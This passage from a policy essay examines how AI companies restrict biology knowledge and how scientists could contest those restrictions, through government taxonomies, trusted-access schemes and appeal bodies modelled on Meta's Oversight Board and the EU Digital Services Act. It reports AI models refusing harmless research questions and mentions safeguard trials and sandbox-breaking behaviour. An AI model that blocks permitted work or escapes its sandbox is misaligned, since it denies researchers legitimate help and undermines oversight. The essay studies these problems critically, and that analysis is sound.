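Scientists might gain little from a government taxonomy if officials wrote it in secret. The NNSA's indicators and the Australia Group's confidential meetings show how easily secrecy arises when security agencies are involved. But it isn't inevitable, since the government published the whole Select Agents list, its criteria and its answers to comments. The best response is to keep secret only the few details that would help an attacker and to use the Select Agents procedure for everything else.

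Political pressure is harder to guard against. No other agency reviewed the June 2026 directive that shut down Fable 5. A government that controlled a hazard taxonomy could use it to restrict embarrassing research on a pollutant or a failed vaccine programme. Statutory criteria and public comment would make such abuse more visible, but the Select Agents law lets the secretary consider any other criteria that seem "appropriate". A law on AI knowledge would need a narrower list of permissible reasons. A US law restricting which lawful scientific information companies' models may give out would also probably face a First Amendment challenge.

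Scientists abroad also worry that a government will present its national interest as safety. Many developing countries already suspect the Australia Group of this, and China has put forward three United Nations resolutions on the peaceful use of technology that reflect the complaint. Brockmann notes that the group can look illegitimate because its membership is limited, its discussions are confidential and its rules affect outsiders. Its membership criteria make this worse. A country must make, export or tranship controlled items to join, so one that only buys laboratory equipment can't, though it depends on the members' decisions as much as anyone.

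Many non-members adopt the Australia Group's lists by choice. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to its rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier (Australia Group, 2026). This is some evidence of sociological legitimacy, but Brockmann suggests that countries may also adopt the lists to become more trusted trading partners. For AI, a taxonomy agreed on by several governments would be better than an American one. Countries that mainly use the models rather than develop them should also have a vote on it, since they would suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

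International agreement would make revision even slower. The Australia Group usually meets twice a year, and any member can block a change. Anthropic, by contrast, substantially cut Opus 5.5's refusals of harmless questions within a week. If a public body had to approve every such adjustment, students would have waited years. Governments could avoid this delay by setting the categories, the permissible reasons and a maximum false positive rate for each field, then letting the company update its classifiers within those limits without approving each update. Slowness also has some value when the science is unsettled. Brockmann explains that governments often hesitate to control a new technology because its important features are still changing, and premature rules could hold back useful research.

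The last objection is that some of the agencies with the most expertise can't easily claim to be neutral. The NIH, for example, funded both of the disputed H5N1 studies. An agency that judges the kind of research it funds may be too lenient, because a strict rule would imply criticism of its past grants. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a new board mainly because they want an arbiter that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. They also report complaints that NIH committees take months to decide who may see genetic data and that some decisions seem arbitrary.

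However, if Congress doesn't act soon, they would let the NIH or similar agencies write the first version of the rules. This is awkward because temporary rules tend to last, and the board would inherit categories chosen by the funder it was meant to replace. An expiry date would help, because the rules would lapse unless an independent body reviewed and renewed them.

### Limits on blocking

Nearly all of this public involvement is meant to stop companies from being too lax. A legal minimum does not help a scientist when an overly strict company blocks her harmless question. If the government listed ten topics that every model must refuse, Anthropic could still have its models refuse most of toxicology as well.

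A public taxonomy would help her only if it also covered what models should answer. It could have three grades: topics that companies must block for the public, topics they may block if they publish a reason, and topics they should leave open. In the Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 resembles the third grade because it puts no restrictions on most biological data.

Governments could protect companies from being sued over answers that the public list classed as safe, without forcing them to answer questions in the open grade. This would remove one financial reason for blocking too much. The protection would have to lapse if new evidence showed that an answer was dangerous. Otherwise, if the public body was slow to update its list, companies could have legal cover for answers they knew were unsafe.

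## Appeals and independent oversight boards

Even if a government listed the topics that models should discuss, a toxicologist would need somewhere to complain when a classifier blocked one of her questions. At present, the company decides the outcome of every option she has. She can report the block and hope that the company adjusts its classifier, ask her employer to apply for trusted access, or, if the company has closed her account, ask it to reconsider.

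### What a scientist can do today

OpenAI has a trusted access scheme for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology, and a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, for those that want its most capable biology models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the scheme's application form and terms, requires an applicant to prove its identity and describe research that fits its institution's mission. Unlike OpenAI's older special access programme, the scheme doesn't require an existing contract. The approved uses are broad, including vaccine development, public health work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", presumably the checks investors make before funding a biotech company.

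The conditions suit large institutions better than small ones. OpenAI asks about controls such as channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most must cover third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms. A university has lawyers and a security office to handle this, but a two-person laboratory at a rural clinic probably doesn't.

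OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It can also add conditions, or change the terms by posting a new version. The form and terms set no deadline for a decision, and they don't entitle rejected applicants to reasons, an appeal or an outside review. They also set no fixed expiry date for approvals, though OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. A laboratory planning a three-year project therefore can't tell whether its access will last that long.

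Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives approved organisations access to Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. In early September 2026, R&D World described it as an invitation-only programme that Anthropic had developed with the US government for selected American organisations. By 9 November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

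Anthropic's public sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, is two sentences long. On it, Anthropic promises to notify organisations that "may be eligible", but doesn't state the criteria, how long a decision takes or what happens to everyone else. An institute that hears nothing for two months can't tell whether Anthropic has rejected its application or hasn't read it yet.

Biologists have good reason to apply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to Opus 5, even though biology blocks fell by about 40% from Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own early testing.

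Approved laboratories must also accept that Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Eligible cybersecurity customers who are already exempt from storage can keep their exemption until a replacement system is ready, but the company mentions no such exception for life scientists. A hospital whose agreement with patients forbids outside storage may have to wait to use Mythos.

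Anthropic has been much more specific in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access, each permitting different work. Individual researchers with a record of reporting software flaws may qualify for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for it within a few days. Reviews for the middle tier can take a few weeks, but qualifying organisations get lowest-tier access while they wait. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier.

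Much of this would transfer to biology. An independent toxicologist with a publication record resembles an independent security researcher with a record of reported flaws. Interim access would also help a laboratory that has to respond to an outbreak before its paperwork is complete. But biologists may be harder to verify, because a security researcher's past reports are fairly direct evidence that she gives dangerous findings to the people who can fix them.

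Approval doesn't guarantee answers either. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 through 50 trials of multistage cyber operations. Without special access, the model's safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With the lowest access tier, they blocked 46 at some point. With the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The lowest tier is for defenders, so it should block some simulated attacks. But a biologist who is granted access to a tier may find that some of their questions are still blocked.

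Scientists who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can appeal separately through a form, and the company's own Safeguards team then investigates. This could correct a case of mistaken identity. It offers much less to the venom researcher whose account Anthropic closed because of where he or she lived, since the company would be reviewing a rule it wrote and applied correctly.

### A framework for managed access

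The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a proposal for controlling access to specialised biological AI tools, such as protein models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) would sort these tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At the other three, people would have to show that they are legitimate users, with stricter checks as the risk rises.

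Carter and Butchello would also let developers vary the checks by level of access, with less stringent criteria for someone who only sends requests to the developer's server than for someone who downloads the model. A researcher who can't meet the requirements for downloading the model might still be able to use it through the server, which is better than giving her either full access or none.

They also give equity the same weight as security. They want criteria that any researcher with a legitimate use can meet, "even under diverse circumstances", and ask the platforms that host these tools to make those criteria "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". Neither OpenAI's form nor Anthropic's sign-up page meets that standard. OpenAI's form at least shows applicants what the company wants to know, but not how it weighs their answers.

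The framework's authority is limited. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other specialists and held a workshop on a draft, but they say their guidance is not prescriptive and expect developers to adapt it. The guidance also concerns tools trained on biological data, so a company like Anthropic would have to decide for itself which risk level applies to a general chatbot.

### Permission and appeal

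A better application process for trusted access still wouldn't be an appeal process. An applicant asks the company to trust her, whereas in an appeal she would argue that the company made a mistake, either in classifying her question or in the rule itself.

In the cut-off formula, vetting lowers *p*, the chance that a request is harmful, for one applicant but doesn't change the company's estimates for everyone else. An appeal against a rule disputes those estimates. The appellant might argue that the company has overestimated *H*, the harm of helping a dangerous person, because the answer is already in standard textbooks, or that it has underestimated *B*, the benefit lost by blocking an honest person, because it hasn't considered work on snakebite.

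Suppose an AI model refuses to answer questions about snake venom from 1,000 scientists around the world. Trusted access would help only the 150 who work for organisations that can pass the vetting. If one of the 1,000 shows that the rule is mistaken, all of them would get their answers, and so would students, nurses and anyone else who asks.

A scientist who appeals against a rule should therefore have to prove more than a laboratory that applies for access. The laboratory needs to show only that the company can safely answer its own questions, while the scientist needs to show that the company can safely answer users it has not vetted. For some knowledge, such as general methods for engineering viruses, the company may well be able to answer the laboratory safely but not unvetted users. Trusted access is then the right remedy, and an appeal ought to fail.

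Wybitul argues that access controls can be a strict improvement when a company requires verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. An honest user can then verify herself and get the answer, or accept the refusal as she does now. Wybitul also wants the system to show her which verification she needs, and he notes that an identity check costs less than two dollars. He wants companies to manually approve people in countries where the usual certificates don't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt most of this without changing their hazard criteria.

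But trusted access could make a bad rule last longer. The scientists most able to embarrass a company work at famous universities and large drug firms, and they are also the most likely to pass its vetting. Once they have access, they have little reason to keep complaining on behalf of the other 850 venom researchers.

Averages can hide the remaining burden too. Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He reasonably concludes that a company could accept this, but such a system might affect nearly every question a virologist asks at work.

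### What appeal bodies have achieved for social media

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer, since they also apply their own rules to people worldwide using fallible classifiers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, responded by creating the Oversight Board, an outside body that began taking cases in 2020. Meta put $130 million into a trust that pays for the Board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

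According to the Board's annual report for 2022, users submitted almost 1.3 million appeals that year and the Board published 12 decisions, or about one for every 108,000 appeals. The Board overturned Meta's original decision in three-quarters of the cases it decided, but it deliberately chooses difficult cases, so this rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong in general.

According to the same report, the Board shortlisted 50 cases, and when Meta reviewed them, it concluded that it had been wrong in 32. Much of the benefit came from making Meta review its own decisions before the Board ruled.

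The Board has also changed some rules. By April 2023 it had made 191 recommendations, and it counted about two-thirds of them as fully or partly implemented or in progress, a generous measure because it includes unfinished work. One early case closely parallels a blocked biology question. Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of its photographs showed nipples. Meta restored the post once the Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway, and recommended better detection of text on images. The appeal led Meta to improve its system for other users too, so that it sent more posts about breast cancer to human reviewers instead of deleting them.

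The Board's weakness is that Meta sets the policies. In January 2025, Meta announced major changes to its rules on hateful conduct and its fact-checking. In April, the Board criticised Meta for making them hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could also rule on posts affected by the changes, but it couldn't block the changes themselves.

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users challenge, free of charge, decisions to remove their content or suspend their accounts, for at least six months afterward. Platforms must give reasons for their answers and can't leave the decision to software alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision isn't binding, but if the user wins, the platform pays the body's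 fees.

The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute that far probably have better cases than most. Even so, a non-binding review that often ends in the user's favor is a fairly cheap check on a company.

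| Route | What someone can ask for | Who decides | Stated time limit | Binding on the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trusted access for biology | Access for an organisation | OpenAI | None | Its own decision |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Access for an organisation | Anthropic, in a scheme developed with the US government | None on the sign-up page | Its own decision |
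| Anthropic's ban appeals | Restoration of an account | Anthropic's Safeguards team | None on the help page | Its own decision |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Reversal of a decision on a post, and advice on policy | Outside board that Meta funds | 90 days in standard cases | Yes on posts, no on policy |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Reversal of a platform's decision | The platform, with qualified staff involved | "Timely" | Its own decision |
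| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Reversal of a platform's decision | Certified independent body | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases | No |

Neither article covers the restrictions that biologists complain about. Both apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. A company isn't moderating a user's public post when its chatbot declines to answer a private question or when it drops a paper from its training data. The articles might apply to removals from a public gallery of user-made chatbots. Regulators may also come to treat a chatbot's web search as a search engine, but the two articles don't cover search engines. To appeal these restrictions, European scientists would need a new law or a company willing to copy the procedure.

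An outside board can't review every complaint about a blocked question. It could, however, hear perhaps 20 disputes a year about whole categories, such as venom toxins or plant viruses, while company staff reviewed individual complaints. If the staff found the same mistake often enough, they could refer the rule that caused it to the board.

### Why removed knowledge is harder to appeal

When the Oversight Board rules in a user's favor, Meta can restore the post in seconds. A company that loses an appeal over a classifier's decision can comply almost as easily by changing a rule or cut-off. But a company that has filtered papers out of a model's training data cannot restore the knowledge by changing a setting, for one user or for everyone.

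If an appeal succeeds, the developer could retrain the model with the papers included, but few appeals would justify this on their own because retraining a leading model takes months and costs a great deal. Continuing to train the finished model on the restored papers would be cheaper, but the restored knowledge would then be available to everyone who uses that version.

If the company wanted only some users to have the knowledge, it could keep a second model for them. Wybitul considers separate models very robust because the unauthorised knowledge is physically absent, but impractical because a company might need dozens of them.

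Supplying the missing documents is the cheapest remedy, and a company can offer it to a single laboratory. It could let approved users' models search a collection of the removed papers. This works best for a scientist with a well-defined question, and less well when the useful answer would have come from connecting 50 papers that nobody thought to look up.

Removable modules like those in the GRAM experiments would solve more of the problem, but those experiments used small models, and a developer would still have to choose the modules' boundaries before training.

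Each of these remedies is slower, more expensive or less complete than changing a classifier, so the best time to contest a data filter is before training. A company could publish the categories it plans to exclude, estimate how much of each scientific field the filter will remove, and invite objections, as the US government does for its Select Agents list. For an existing model, the company could provide the excluded documents immediately and apply the ruling to its next model.

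A company that promises to restore papers in "the next model" should define that phrase carefully. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and companies can build several releases on one round of pretraining. If the promise applies to the next pretraining run, scientists might see two or three upgrades before anything changes. The company should therefore set a deadline and announce when the corrected data has gone into a model.

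The company also has to keep records. If it deletes the filtered papers and the scores its classifier gave them, nobody can later work out what it removed or why.

### How an appeal by virologists might work

Suppose a developer publishes the share of papers its filter removes from each field, and an international society of virologists learns that the filter has removed 3,000 of 5,000 papers on how antibodies recognise mosquito-borne viruses. The society's members use such work to design vaccines, but the developer excluded the papers because they might also help someone alter a virus to evade immunity.

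The society first needs standing, the right to bring the appeal. An individual virologist would struggle to show that the filter had harmed her, because she never received a refusal, but a society can speak for the whole field. The developer should grant the society standing regardless of its country or whether its members are paying customers, since an appeal doesn't give anyone access to the papers' contents through the model. Biosecurity groups should also be able to appeal, in case the filter keeps something it should remove. The procedure would fail at this stage if only customers could use it. It would also fail if the developer didn't publish the removal rates, because the society wouldn't know it had anything to appeal.

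The developer holds most of the evidence, so it should have to produce a random sample of what it removed. Suppose its filter removed 3,000 papers and reviewers read 300 of them. They judge 240 harmless and 15 hazardous, and disagree about the other 45. If the sample is typical, the filter removed about 2,400 harmless papers, 150 hazardous ones and 450 disputed ones. Because the sample is small, these estimates are rough, and the true number of hazardous papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 240.

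The society also has to show that the loss matters. It could ask the developer to train two small models, one with the papers and one without, and have vaccine researchers work with both. That would be better evidence of *B* than exam questions, but results from small models may not hold for a large one. If the reviewers demanded proof that the filter had delayed a particular vaccine, the society would almost certainly lose, since nobody can identify a discovery that didn't happen.

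Five reviewers then examine the case in confidence. They need the same mix of backgrounds and the same independence as any panel on hazard criteria, and neither the developer nor the society should be able to appoint a majority. The reviewers see the labelling rules, the sampled papers and the developer's reasons for thinking them dangerous.

The society can't see all of this, so it is hard for it to answer the developer's best argument. British courts partly solve this problem in security cases by using a special advocate, who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party but can't reveal the evidence to them. The society could have a similar advocate, ideally a virologist it trusts. The advocate might still miss something that a member of the society would have spotted immediately, so the reviewers should release whatever they safely can.

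Suppose the developer shows that a better classifier would restore 2,280 of the 2,400 harmless papers but let through 15 of the 150 hazardous ones. The reviewers must then decide whether the benefit of the 2,280 papers justifies the risk from the 15. That is partly a question of values, and they should say so instead of presenting their vote as a finding about virology.

The answer may also depend on the type of model, because a developer can block a closed model's dangerous answers after release but can't recall an open-weight model. The reviewers could therefore reasonably allow the 2,280 papers in a closed model's training data but keep them out of an open-weight model's until the classifier improves.

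A review deadline has to fit the training calendar. If training starts on 1 March and a review takes 90 days, the review must begin by 1 December, and the society needs the removal rates some weeks before that. Developers usually keep their training dates secret from competitors. To avoid revealing them, they could hold reviews at fixed times, perhaps twice a year, and apply the latest rulings to the next training run. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the developer could keep the exclusion for one more run, after which the exclusion would lapse unless the reviewers renewed it. Without a rule like this, a developer could keep its filter simply by delaying the review.

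When the reviewers decide, they should publish the number of papers in each group, their reasons and any dissent. They would withhold the titles of the 150 hazardous papers and any parts of the labelling rules that would help readers find them. A one-line statement that the exclusion was "necessary for security" would be of no use to the next society with a similar complaint.

If the society wins, the developer can give all users a searchable collection of the harmless papers within days and add those papers to the training data for its next pretraining run. In the meantime, it can offer the 450 disputed papers to vetted laboratories. The society might reasonably call this a partial victory, since its unaffiliated members still can't use the disputed papers.

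The developer could still ignore the ruling. It might decide that the better classifier costs too much, or quietly restore the old filter a year later. A contract with the reviewing body could make the ruling binding, and a law could impose fines for breaking it. Someone independent would also have to check the training data, because the society couldn't otherwise tell whether the developer had trained the model on the restored papers.
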